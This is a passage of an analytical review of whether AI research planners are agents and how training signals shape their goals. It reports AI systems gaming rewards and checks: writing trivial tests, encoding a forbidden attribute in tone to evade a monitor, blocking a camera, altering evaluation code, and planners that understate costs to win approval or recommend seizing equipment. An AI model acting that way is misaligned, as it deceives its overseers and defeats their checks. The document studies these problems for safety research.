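Ngo accepted that good plans are consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense but thought this left out a difference between systems. He described a planner that takes any situation and any goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. The situation might be hypothetical, such as a battery laboratory on the Moon. The plan would work if the laboratory existed, but the planner isn't trying to get anything done there. Ngo later wrote that such a system does consequentialist reasoning "without itself being a consequentialist". In his account, a consequentialist must also use its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve its goals.

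Yudkowsky agreed that this planner was a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous "on the margins". But he doubted that training on imaginary situations would reliably produce a system whose goals concerned only imaginary situations. He also pointed out that a plan that would harm its readers in an imaginary laboratory might also harm readers in a real one.

Then he asked what happens when somebody types in the real situation. The planner receives a description of the actual laboratory, including its glovebox and faded cells, and returns a plan that works there, though nothing inside the planner has changed. He told Soares that the planner is by this point one line of code away from carrying out the plan. He thought the danger came from the structure of planning, and that people mistakenly attributed it to some inner property of caring about reality.

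This is a persuasive argument that the planner can be dangerous, but it can also be used to argue that the planner isn't an agent. If the planner wasn't an agent when it planned for the Moon, and nothing inside it has changed, then it isn't one when it plans for the real laboratory, at least on definitions based on what goes on inside a system. Carlsmith's definition, for example, gives the same answer in both cases, because the planner has no objective of its own in either. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he says the planner becomes dangerous without gaining any "psychological agency". He and the supporters of the split may therefore agree that the planner isn't an agent but disagree about how reassuring that is.

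The real situation differs from the imaginary one in practice because it contains the people about to read the plan. If the description mentions them, the planner can search for wording that affects them.

### How much of the search is about people

Ngo thought of a plan as having a part that helps the people who carry it out and a part that works against them. He didn't think anyone could separate the two cleanly, but he hoped the helpful part could be much larger. Perhaps a planner could spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He also suggested passing on only the plan's broad outline. As discussed earlier for short plans, this leaves the executor more decisions, but it can still leave the hardest one with the planner.

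Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good part. People distinguish between solving a problem and manipulating someone, but in a search both are outputs that lead to the result. He added that a system that designs molecular machines is lethal even if it spends only 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finished the thought.

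The battery figures suggest that the share of time matters less than how the planner scores plans. With two steps available, the sensor plan yields 0.92 bits and running experiment A twice yields 0.74. Suppose the planner multiplies these gains by the chance that the researchers approve the plan. They approve 95% of plans to run A twice, but only half of honest plans to build a sensor, because sensors are expensive. The scores are 0.70 for running A twice and 0.46 for the sensor, so the planner recommends running A twice.

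Now suppose the search also finds a version of the sensor plan that understates the cost, and the researchers would approve this version 90% of the time. It scores 0.83, the highest of any plan, so the planner recommends it. The planner only has to find one such version, so it doesn't matter whether it spent 1% or 50% of its time on them. If the score leaves out approval, understating the cost doesn't raise it, and the planner recommends the sensor with its true cost, though the researchers may well refuse.

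Yudkowsky is right that nothing in the search distinguishes the misleading plan in kind from the others. But Ngo is also right that systems can differ a lot in how much they use their readers as a means to an end, and in this example the difference is a single multiplication.

Yudkowsky doubted that builders would get a harmless planner by default. He compared a planner that is superhuman at science but can't manipulate people to an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He said such an AI could be built in principle, but the first system that learns to drive red cars will very probably be able to drive blue ones too. Asked whether an AI could be good only at designing molecular machines, he answered "Perhaps, but not by default". Ngo replied that AI systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without a search general enough to even try to take over the world. Yudkowsky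 agreed, so their disagreement was about how far that could continue.

### A list of plans that would work

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) presents a partly fictionalised dialogue with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, with no planner to choose a plan or act on one. He argues that most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources and handing work to something that pursues goals, because that is a fairly simple way to get difficult things done. And most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, since human values are complicated and plans don't satisfy them by accident.

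People could read the plans and reject the bad ones, but Raemon doubts that they could always tell which plans are bad, and points out that they might have to read a great many. If one plan in 100 million is both effective and acceptable, and each takes ten hours to check, finding it would take over 100,000 years of reading on average. Readers could find it much faster by comparing plans and steering the search towards the better ones. But as Raemon notes, a system trained to produce plans that look reasonable may produce bad plans that look reasonable.

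The argument also depends on how simple the plans have to be. For every plan that amounts to "build a powerful agent and let it handle this", there is another that lists the steps the agent would have taken, though that list may be enormous. A plan for ten experiments in a row, each with two possible results, needs 1,023 instructions to cover every case. With ten possible results for each experiment, it needs more than a billion. A plan that people can read therefore has to leave later decisions to something that can reason, such as a scientist or the planner itself. A commenter under the dialogue gave an example from chess, where the plan is to open with the queen's pawn, look at the board, and ask for another plan.

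Ngo responded by replacing "cure cancer" with nine other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster through solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, where programs search very effectively without seizing anything. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. He asked what makes curing cancer more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess.

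Commenters suggested that the answer depends on how difficult the task is and how much it involves the real world. One described how even chess could go wrong if the search covers more than the board. The plan most likely to beat a grandmaster might start with a friendly question about a recent trip to Madrid, to let him know that his opponent has found out about his affair. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do better at such tasks, but replied that a system can do them very well without being highly agentic.

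I think what a system searches over matters more here than how powerful the search is. With enough computing power, a program could try every arrangement of 100 atoms and pick the smallest one that works as a logic gate. That search would be very powerful, but no arrangement of 100 atoms is a plan for manipulating anyone. A battery planner that can only put experiments A, B and C in order is similarly limited, but one that writes free text about suppliers, budgets and colleagues could produce a plan that involves manipulating them.

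#### How agentic is the first AI that can do it?

Ngo wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would be. He said that showing a highly agentic AI would do undesirable things when asked to cure cancer doesn't answer this, because such an AI would do undesirable things when asked to do almost anything. He compared AI systems with people, whose intelligence is general but better suited to building civilisations than to doing mathematics. Humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis. A scientific AI might be better suited to mathematics than to building civilisations.

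### A plan to build an agent

A thought experiment prompted by the same debate starts with a system that seems about as far from an agent as possible. A developer has a very capable text predictor with no goals of its own, and asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It suggests buying them online. The developer asks for more creative ideas, and it writes a short program that:

1. asks a language model for a list of strategies;
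2. asks the model for code to carry out each one;
3. runs the code.

The predictor wrote this program because its training data include plenty about language models that can write code and a helpful expert might plausibly give such an answer, not because it was plotting anything. The developer doesn't run the program. If someone did, it might crash, order paperclips a dozen times, or start improving its own code and calling more copies of the model. In that last case, text predictions and a few clumsy scripts would together form an agent.

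This is less far-fetched for research than for paperclips. If a laboratory asked for the fastest way to find out why the battery cells fade, a planner could reasonably recommend software that proposes experiments, sends them to a robot, reads the results and repeats. Systems that do this kind of work already exist, as the enzyme design system described earlier shows, so the planner wouldn't need to write the program. A laboratory that took the advice would then be running an agent, even though the planner itself would be no more of an agent than before.

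The split does offer some protection here. A reviewer can easily spot a recommendation to buy an autonomous laboratory and reject it. The same thing is much harder to spot in a thousand lines of instrument code, which is another reason detailed plans leave executors with less control than they seem to.

The person who proposed the thought experiment later said that optimising the steps of a plan is a separate skill from executing it or wanting it executed, and that agency is mostly a measure of the latter. Supporters of the split believe something very similar. Ngo might have been expected to agree, but he thought it clearly false that agency has nothing to do with how powerfully a system optimises. He also thought it misleading to imagine a complete plan followed by an agentic execution, because people have to think while they carry out plans. He was equally critical of Yudkowsky's claim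 about a single line of code, which he thought true in the limit of very advanced AI but confusing for realistic systems. So when he defends less agentic planners, he expects a gradual difference between planning and acting, which depends on what a system is good at, rather than a clean break.

### When one component has most of the intelligence

Drexler would limit agency by dividing the work among many components. In a July 2022 review of research proposals, Soares objected to an earlier version of this idea, in which separate AI services each do a narrow job. He expected that either the services would lack what is central to intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would become so generally intelligent that it alone would raise the whole problem of controlling AI.

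In a research system, that component would probably be the planner. Suppose one component proposes experiments, another estimates costs, a third writes robot code and a fourth checks for hazards. If ordinary software could replace the last three with almost no effect on the laboratory's work, dividing the system into four has done little to reduce what the planner can work out.

Drexler's later open agency model partly accepts this, since it allows one very capable AI model to fill several roles. Its claims about agency depend on prompts, competing plans, bounded tasks and independent review, none of which requires a weak planner. Soares's objection is therefore stronger against the hope that narrow components will be enough than against the hope that people can keep a powerful component in a limited role. A defender could add that people can check the planner's output against a formal specification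 where someone can write one, but nobody can yet write one for "find out why these cells fade, and don't do anything we'd regret".

Yudkowsky warned against the opposite mistake of inspecting a cat neuron by neuron, finding that no neuron pursues mice, and concluding that the cat doesn't either. Similarly, a laboratory system might pursue its goal quite effectively even if none of its components has much general intelligence.

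### World models without preferences

Bengio and colleagues accept much of the case against the split. They call planning an optimisation problem and describe it as reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will be most successful. But they argue that a system can have the knowledge needed for planning without preferring any outcome. Their Scientist AI answers each question with a probability, and only one probability is correct given the data and its prior assumptions. The system therefore has no freedom to choose an answer because of the effects it would have. It also starts afresh with each question and has no memory in which a goal could persist.

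This protection doesn't fully apply to research plans. "How likely is experiment A to find lithium if plating is the cause?" has one correct answer, but "What should we do next?" usually has many acceptable ones. A system that chooses among them has the freedom that Bengio and colleagues wanted to remove. If the researchers asked only questions of the first kind and let a simple program compare the answers, that program would still carry out the search, and Yudkowsky's argument would apply to the system and the program together.

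Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, goes further and questions why people expect intelligent systems to want things at all. Every intelligence people have known evolved biologically, and he thinks this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence in general. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, draws on Drexler and suggests that the word "goal" covers two different things: the drives that evolved creatures keep in every context, including self-preservation, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems, which do nothing unless someone asks them something.

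That is a good reason not to expect a battery planner to fear being switched off, but a weaker reason to expect its plans to be harmless. The two-step planner discussed earlier had no evolved drive to own a sensor, yet it recommended acquiring one because the sensor served its narrow target. A goal that a user writes into the prompt is just as narrow. It lasts only as long as the prompt, but somebody can keep supplying it.

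#### Asking for action plans

Bengio and colleagues concede that asking for action plans could introduce "a degree of agency", for two reasons. Sampling high-probability plans may resemble maximising a reward. And a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules may push the system towards loopholes in them.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any preference. Suppose that 99% of the plans battery laboratories write are ordinary, and 1% involve taking over the department's shared equipment without permission. The researchers ask, "Given that we found the cause by the deadline, which plan did we follow?" This is a question about probability, and a system with no goals can answer it. With a relaxed deadline, ordinary plans succeed 10% of the time and takeovers 90%. The probability that a successful plan was a takeover is

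(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8%

With a very tight deadline, ordinary plans succeed only 0.1% of the time, while takeovers still succeed 90% of the time. The same formula now gives a 90% chance that the system's answer is a takeover. The system still only outputs what successful laboratories would have done, but making the task harder changed its usual answer from an ordinary plan to a takeover. This is a small example of Wentworth's argument, which doesn't depend on whether the system is an agent.

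Some of the remedies that Bengio and colleagues propose work better than others on this example. One, which they also propose for forecasts, is an imaginary world in which the system's answer has no influence. The plan still includes the takeover, and people in the real world may follow that plan, much as Yudkowsky warned about plans for imaginary laboratories.

Another remedy is a guardrail, an extra copy of the system that estimates whether a plan would violate any plausible interpretation of the safety rules and blocks it if the risk is too high. If the guardrail catches 95% of the takeover plans and lets every ordinary plan through, takeovers still make up 31% of the plans that reach the researchers under the tight deadline, down from 90% without the guardrail. The researchers would still need to read the plans.

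Bengio and colleagues would also reject questions whose premise is very improbable. A cut-off of 5% would block the question under the tight deadline, where the chance of success is only about 1%, but allow it under the relaxed deadline, where the chance is about 11%. The cut-off is the most effective of the three remedies in this example, but it prevents the planner from answering the hardest questions, which are often the ones people most want help with.

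### Differences in words and differences in behaviour

A fair amount of this dispute is about words. Yudkowsky applies "consequentialist" to the work of planning, while Ngo applies it to a system that chooses its own actions. They can both be right about the planner for imaginary situations, because they expect it to do the same things. Boudry reserves one sense of "goal" for evolved drives, while Bengio and colleagues count any preference for one outcome over another. A planner trained to favour dramatic results therefore has a goal by their definition, but not in Boudry's stricter sense. Ngo at one point treats agency as close to "having a comparative advantage in taking-over-world style tasks". By that standard, a brilliant battery planner has hardly any agency, even if it changes its plans whenever it learns that the technician is unreliable.

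Experiments could test other disagreements. Researchers could take a planner that writes good plans, connect it to tools without retraining it, and measure how much of its competence remains when it has to act. Yudkowsky's remark about a single line of code suggests that most of it would, at least for a very capable planner. Ngo's remark about thinking during execution suggests a larger loss in realistic systems. The study by He and colleagues gives Ngo some support, since the AI often failed even when it had a correct plan. But that was an early model in a rigid simulation, and the gap between planning and execution could be much smaller for a better model.

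Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagree about whether a planner's abilities develop together. If Yudkowsky is right about red and blue cars, a planner that becomes superhuman at chemistry will by default also become good at predicting and influencing the chemists. Ngo would expect that a planner could become much better at one than the other. Wentworth's argument implies that the share of plans that involve acquiring money, equipment or control should rise as tasks get harder. Researchers can count such plans without agreeing on whether the planner is an agent.

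Yudkowsky's argument against the hypothetical planner doesn't require the planner to object when researchers throw its plan away. The observation that a planner does nothing in that case is the one most favorable to supporters of the split, but it doesn't help settle any of this.

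## How does the way a planner is trained affect its agency?

Two planners can write the same battery plan even though their training rewarded different things. Most of the training methods discussed here repeat a loop in which the model writes several plans for the same research goal, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring plans more likely. Developers can change where the score comes from without changing what a plan looks like.

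Training a planner to score well makes some goals more likely than others, but the score doesn't automatically become the planner's goal. Bengio and colleagues warn of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. A planner rewarded for informative experiments might come to favour information, or something that was only correlated with high scores, such as expensive equipment.

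Kenton and colleagues apply their causal test for detecting agents to training as well as to finished systems. For a planner, this means identifying what would have to be different for training to produce a different planner.

| Training signal | What earns a high score | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Matching published plans | The published plans |
| Rubric | Meeting a list of criteria, in a grader's view | The criteria or the grader |
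| Approval | Convincing human readers | The readers' judgement |
| Outcome reward | Good results when somebody runs the plan | How the laboratory responds to the plan |

Only outcome reward makes training depend on what happens in the laboratory.

### Imitating published plans

An imitating planner learns to predict the text of existing plans piece by piece. Its score depends on how well it predicts the published plan, so writing a better plan would lower its score. This training doesn't reward the planner for preferring one experimental result to another, so it is the closest of the four to a system that only writes what a competent electrochemist would write.

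A planner trained to imitate electrochemists' plans may still pick up their goals. Electrochemists want grants, publications and better equipment, and their plans reflect this. If they habitually request a new sensor, the planner's plans will include that request too, whether or not the sensor would help. Papers also mostly describe experiments that worked, so the plans the planner learns from have already been selected for their results.

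Imitation can also produce bad planners. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on reference plans that another model had extracted from papers. After training, its plans met 3.4% of the grading criteria, down from 12.0%, although the reference plans met 24.1%. The model copied the reference plans' style, down to the first word, but began to ignore explicit requirements. The reference plans were rather vague summaries, so more detailed ones might have worked better.

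### Scoring plans against a rubric

The main method of Goel and colleagues grades plans on paper. They wanted something that would work in fields such as medicine, where letting a half-trained planner learn by trial and error would be slow, wasteful and often unethical. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads a published paper and picks out up to three insights. For each one, it writes the research goal that the scientists faced before they had the insight, 15 criteria that a good plan should meet, and a reference solution.
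2. A second model cuts each list to ten criteria and keeps the best of the three candidates.
3. The planner sees only the research goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words.
4. A grader checks the plan against the ten criteria. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, which cover matters such as cost, ethics and overlooked flaws.
5. The reward is the fraction of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format.

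A plan that meets seven of the ten criteria scores 0.7, or −0.3 if it exceeds the length limit. The limit exists because longer plans tend to satisfy more criteria and AI graders favour length.

The grader is a frozen copy of the planner from before training. This is less circular than it sounds because the grader is given the criteria and the reference solution, and checking a plan against them is easier than writing one.

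To test the result, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare the model's plans for 100 research goals before and after training. Three experts judged each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans scored 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They also rated 84% of the extracted criteria as necessary for a good plan. But they found it slightly less clear how to carry out the trained model's plans, and preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time.

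#### Learning to satisfy the grader

A rubric rewards plans that look sound to the grader, even if they aren't. During training, the scores given by the frozen copy kept rising, but after about 120 steps a stronger model's assessments no longer showed improvement. The later plans included more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the frozen copy's scores, so they used the version from step 100.

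A planner can also score well by restating the research goal if the goal already contains some of the grading criteria. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that earlier methods leaked criteria into the goal by drawing both from the same parts of a paper. They measured this leakage at between 11.9% and 34.1% in existing datasets, and reduced it to 3.7% by taking the goal from a paper's background and the criteria from its methods and experiments.

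Other developers change the grader. *Debate as Reward* (2026) replaces the single grader with a committee of AI models. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trains an idea generator on a learned estimate of scientific impact, and finds that this produces more impactful ideas than imitation does, according to a citation-weighted evaluation. This kind of training never involves running an experiment or waiting for the result to be cited, so the generator can only learn to produce ideas that the estimator scores as impactful.

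The goals that a rubric could plausibly instil are therefore about the text, such as covering every requirement, appearing thorough, and perhaps impressing a particular grader. Training doesn't reward the planner for what the laboratory does next, but the planner can still become much better at planning. If the criteria require a response to every likely obstacle, it learns to write plans that can continue when the supplier is late or the glovebox breaks. Rubric training can thus make the combined system more persistent without giving the planner any goal about the outcome.

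### Approval by human readers

Training a planner on human approval rewards it for writing plans that convince people. Developers usually can't ask people to judge every plan a model writes in training, so they collect some judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rest.

*TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each scientist's annotations, then trains a planner to produce ideas that scientist would like. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before it is scored, so that persuasive wording doesn't raise its score. A quality judge also subtracts points from ideas that misrepresent or repeat earlier work, or that would have little value even if they succeeded.

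The rewriting handles style better than substance. In the earlier example, a planner recommended a version of the sensor plan that understated the cost, because the researchers were more likely to approve it. A neutral rewrite would still contain the false cost unless the rewriter or the judge checked it.

A planner trained on approval has to model its readers. Learning which colleagues dislike expensive proposals is useful, but it can also help the planner get a bad plan accepted. A well-known form of this problem is sycophancy, where language models trained on people's ratings learn to tell users what they want to hear. The planner could end up with the goal of getting approval, which concerns people as well as text.

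How much training encourages a planner to influence its readers depends on whether its reward can include later effects on them. In *TIGER*, a fixed reward model scores one plan at a time, so making a researcher more trusting next month would not increase the planner's reward. It could if developers kept collecting new ratings and rewarded the planner for approval over a whole project.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

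Rubrics and approval both rely on people, or models standing in for them, being able to recognise a good plan before anyone tries it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this by having 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea about prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers weren't told which kind they had. Each spent an average of 103 hours implementing the idea and then wrote a short paper.

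Reviewers had already scored the ideas on paper in an earlier study. Another 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, now scored the finished projects. All scores are out of 10:

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
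| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once.

Changes the researchers made during the work explain little of the drop. They could adjust experimental details but not the central method, and they made about three changes per project in both groups. In six AI projects, they replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusion.

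A better explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess whether the experiments would work. Several wrote that an idea would be exciting if they did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that few of the first reviewers had mentioned. For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterward.

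The study covers one narrow kind of research and an older model, so the size of the gap may not apply to current planners. But the gap is a serious problem for any training signal based on how plans read. If a planner's ideas look better than they are, training it on how they look may widen the gap. Si and colleagues suggest using experimental results as the reward instead, either directly or through a model that predicts them. This would probably produce better planners, and it would also make laboratory work part of their training.

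### Training on results

Training a planner with outcome reward requires an executor that can run very many plans. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one for machine learning in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A model proposes an idea in ordinary language, a coding model turns it into a change to an existing program, and a cluster runs the program and returns a score. They used it on two tasks, training a small language model quickly and improving a method for teaching a model mathematics.

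They first used the scores to guide a search, without retraining the planner. In each round, they gave the model earlier ideas and asked it for variations and new ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a class of Stanford students (68.8%). It cut the training time on the other task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

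They then retrained the planner itself with the score as its reward, and gave an idea zero if its program failed to run. The average score on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round didn't improve. On the other task, two simple changes made up 51 of the planner's 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

The planner never touched the computers, but it had apparently learned to propose ideas its executor could handle. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the reasoning became much shorter during training. This resembles the battery planner that switches to experiment A after hearing that the technician skips steps, except that this planner adapted through training.

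Rewarding outcomes can also lead models to cheat on the measurement. During early development, models changed the program several times in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues locked the evaluation code. The models need not have intended to cheat, because a reward based on a measured result favours anything that improves that result.

#### Predicting the results instead

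Running every idea a planner proposes during training is expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a typical training run of 100 updates, each with 32 research situations and eight proposals per situation. The resulting 25,600 experiments, at 45 hours of processor time each, would take about 1.15 million hours and cost over $16 million.

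Their method, LM2LM, has a frozen language model predict how much each proposal would help, based on records of real experiments, and uses that prediction as the reward. This creates a new risk that training favours proposals the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues therefore occasionally test some of the highest-rated proposals in real experiments and add the results to the records. Without these updates, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance.

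On new tasks involving ordinary language models, proposals from the trained planner, LM2LM, improved prediction by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general-purpose model. However, LM2LM won only 57% of direct comparisons with GPT-6-sol, and 39% of LM2LM's proposals made the model worse. Imitation again did badly, as a planner trained on 300 earlier proposals did more harm with its average proposal than the untrained planner did.

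These planners are more plausibly goal-directed than those trained on rubrics, because their training selected proposals for measured or predicted effects. But their horizon is short. LM2LM rewards each proposal for its own gain, and Si and colleagues also score ideas one at a time. A battery planner trained this way would never learn to recommend building the sensor, just as the one-step planner never picked it. It would learn to do so only if the reward for the later sensor test also counted towards the decision to build the sensor, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning over several steps.

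### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a way to train a system to take useful early steps without rewarding it for later results. At each step, the system receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help in future.

Suppose the battery planner recommends one step at a time, and one possible step is to adjust the instrument so that it always reports metallic lithium. As calculated earlier, this raises the information recorded over two runs of experiment A from 0.74 to about 0.9 bits, although the readings are worthless. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the adjustment with the 0.9 bits, so the planner learns to recommend it. Under MONA, the adjustment brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who understands the instrument forecasts no benefit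 from it. The overseer can forecast 0.92 bits from building the sensor, so the planner can still learn to recommend that.

The planner can therefore behave in a far-sighted way, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a version of this. At any step, ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. If a battery planner trained with MONA learned that its technician skips steps, it would have reason to change its recommendation only if that changed what the overseer approved.

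#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to one point for writing valid, correct tests and up to one for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set with the same answer for every test, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of proper tests.

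In the second, the model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty by conveying nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without that information. The model trained with MONA got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

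The third was a simple grid in which the system was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected this, so the system could score twice by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the published data, that ordinary training led to blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to blocking in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

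None of these systems planned research, and the language models worked over only two steps. But the experiments separate two easily confused reasons a system can learn to prepare for the future. Either preparation led to better results in training, or somebody who understood the preparation approved of it.

#### When approval depends on results

The protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on observed outcomes. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with a test. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and rewarded the summary if the copy's decision was right. The system soon learned to hide nationality in the summaries' tone again, because doing so influenced the copy's decisions.

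They describe a range of possible overseers. At the cautious end, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. The overseer could instead judge how useful the step would be to the AI, or hire better forecasters. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real result and bases approval on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. LM2LM falls somewhere in between. It scores forecasts, but the forecaster keeps learning from experiments the planner proposed.

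MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A planner that writes a two-hundred-line protocol at once has taken one step, even if the protocol takes months to carry out. If one line rigs the instrument and the overseer mistakes it for routine maintenance, the overseer will approve the plan. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which favours short plans over detailed ones.

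#### What MONA costs

The obvious drawback is that the planner won't learn good ideas that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. Many scientific experiments also looked pointless to experienced colleagues, and a planner trained this way would tend not to suggest such experiments.

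*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for avoiding this loss, which is that the rewards for individual steps, added up over the rest of the task, must rank the best actions above all the others. If the overseer values the sensor at 0.6 bits instead of 0.92, the sensor ranks below running A twice, and the planner learns the worse plan. But letting the overseer's ranking override the recorded result is also what protects against rigging the instrument, so developers can't remove every disagreement between the two without losing that protection.

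Good overseers may also be hard to build. The camera experiment used a perfect overseer. Heath replaced it with models that learned to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best of these, the system was never observed cheating, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so much of the shortfall may come from the short training. The lack of cheating is not much of a success if the planner avoided it only because it had learned very little.

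Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, where people could usually detect and correct cheating.

### Cutting the training objective off from the world

MONA still trains a system to choose actions, which Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. During training, their Scientist AI adjusts only its own parameters, to bring its probabilities closer to the ones that its data and prior assumptions imply. Unlike a system trained on outcomes, it can't improve its score by changing the laboratory, because nothing that happens there affects the score. It can do so only by changing its estimates.

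They also answer the worry that a simulated environment could teach the same bad habits as a real one. The Scientist AI considers many explanations instead of settling on one rewarding policy, and it answers all kinds of questions, not just those about how to reach a goal. They argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would also be at a disadvantage, because the prior they use halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Ten bits of hidden instructions would therefore make a theory 1,024 times less likely. Pursuing the agenda would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions.

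This seems sound for predictions from a fixed set of data. In research, however, people run the experiments that the system proposes and add the results to its data, so the laboratory affects what the system learns. The system still needn't learn to steer the laboratory, since each round of training treats the latest results as evidence and doesn't reward the proposal that led to them. The isolation would be weaker if developers compared several versions and kept the one whose experiments had turned out best, because they would then be selecting on outcomes even though no single training run did.

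Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on how agency could emerge unexpectedly. Their proposal is also largely untested at scale, because the methods it relies on have so far handled only short theories in narrow fields.

#### Choosing plans for their scientific value

A less demanding suggestion is to select plans for their scientific value, regardless of how anyone will use them. Its supporters compare research to chess, where a powerful search can stay harmless because it covers only the board. Similarly, graders could reward a plan for testing a hypothesis well and ignore whether the result would bring in money, influence policy or win the laboratory more equipment.

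Rubric training already comes fairly close to judging a plan only on its logic. Developers can include criteria about the plan's logic, such as "the experiment distinguishes plating from electrolyte breakdown", and leave out criteria about its effects on people, such as "the plan will secure further funding". Leaving out the second kind removes one obvious reason for a planner to manipulate its readers.

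Sceptics reply that keeping the search inside such a limited domain is the hard part, because no one has written exact rules for scientific value as they have for chess. Training also shapes a planner's behaviour without fixing the reasons for it. A planner that cares about sound experiments and one that cares about high marks would write much the same plans as long as sound experiments got high marks. The ideation–execution study also suggests that judging an idea's value before the experiment is run is unreliable. Developers who respond by checking the results are rewarding outcomes again, though perhaps a narrower outcome such as whether the experiment settled the question.

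### Models that first learned to act

Developers rarely train a planner from scratch. They usually start with a general-purpose model, which may already have learned to use tools, run programs and finish long tasks. If a laboratory removed such a model's tools and asked it only for plans, would it still be as goal-directed as before?

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether first learning to act affects a planner's agency. A direct test would compare a planner trained this way with an otherwise identical one that wasn't.

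Removing a model's tools, like disconnecting the robot in the earlier example, does not remove any tendencies the model acquired while using them. It is uncertain whether those tendencies show up in its plans. A model that learned to keep working until a program ran might write plans with many fallback options, or it might treat planning as a different kind of task and write plans like any other planner.

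Further training on plans could weaken such tendencies, but it won't necessarily. Goel and colleagues think their rubric training may mostly bring out planning abilities that the model already had. Farquhar and colleagues caution that MONA removes an incentive to cheat over several steps but doesn't guarantee that the system won't cheat this way. If developers have given a model a "character" by other means, it may pursue strategies that its later training never rewarded.

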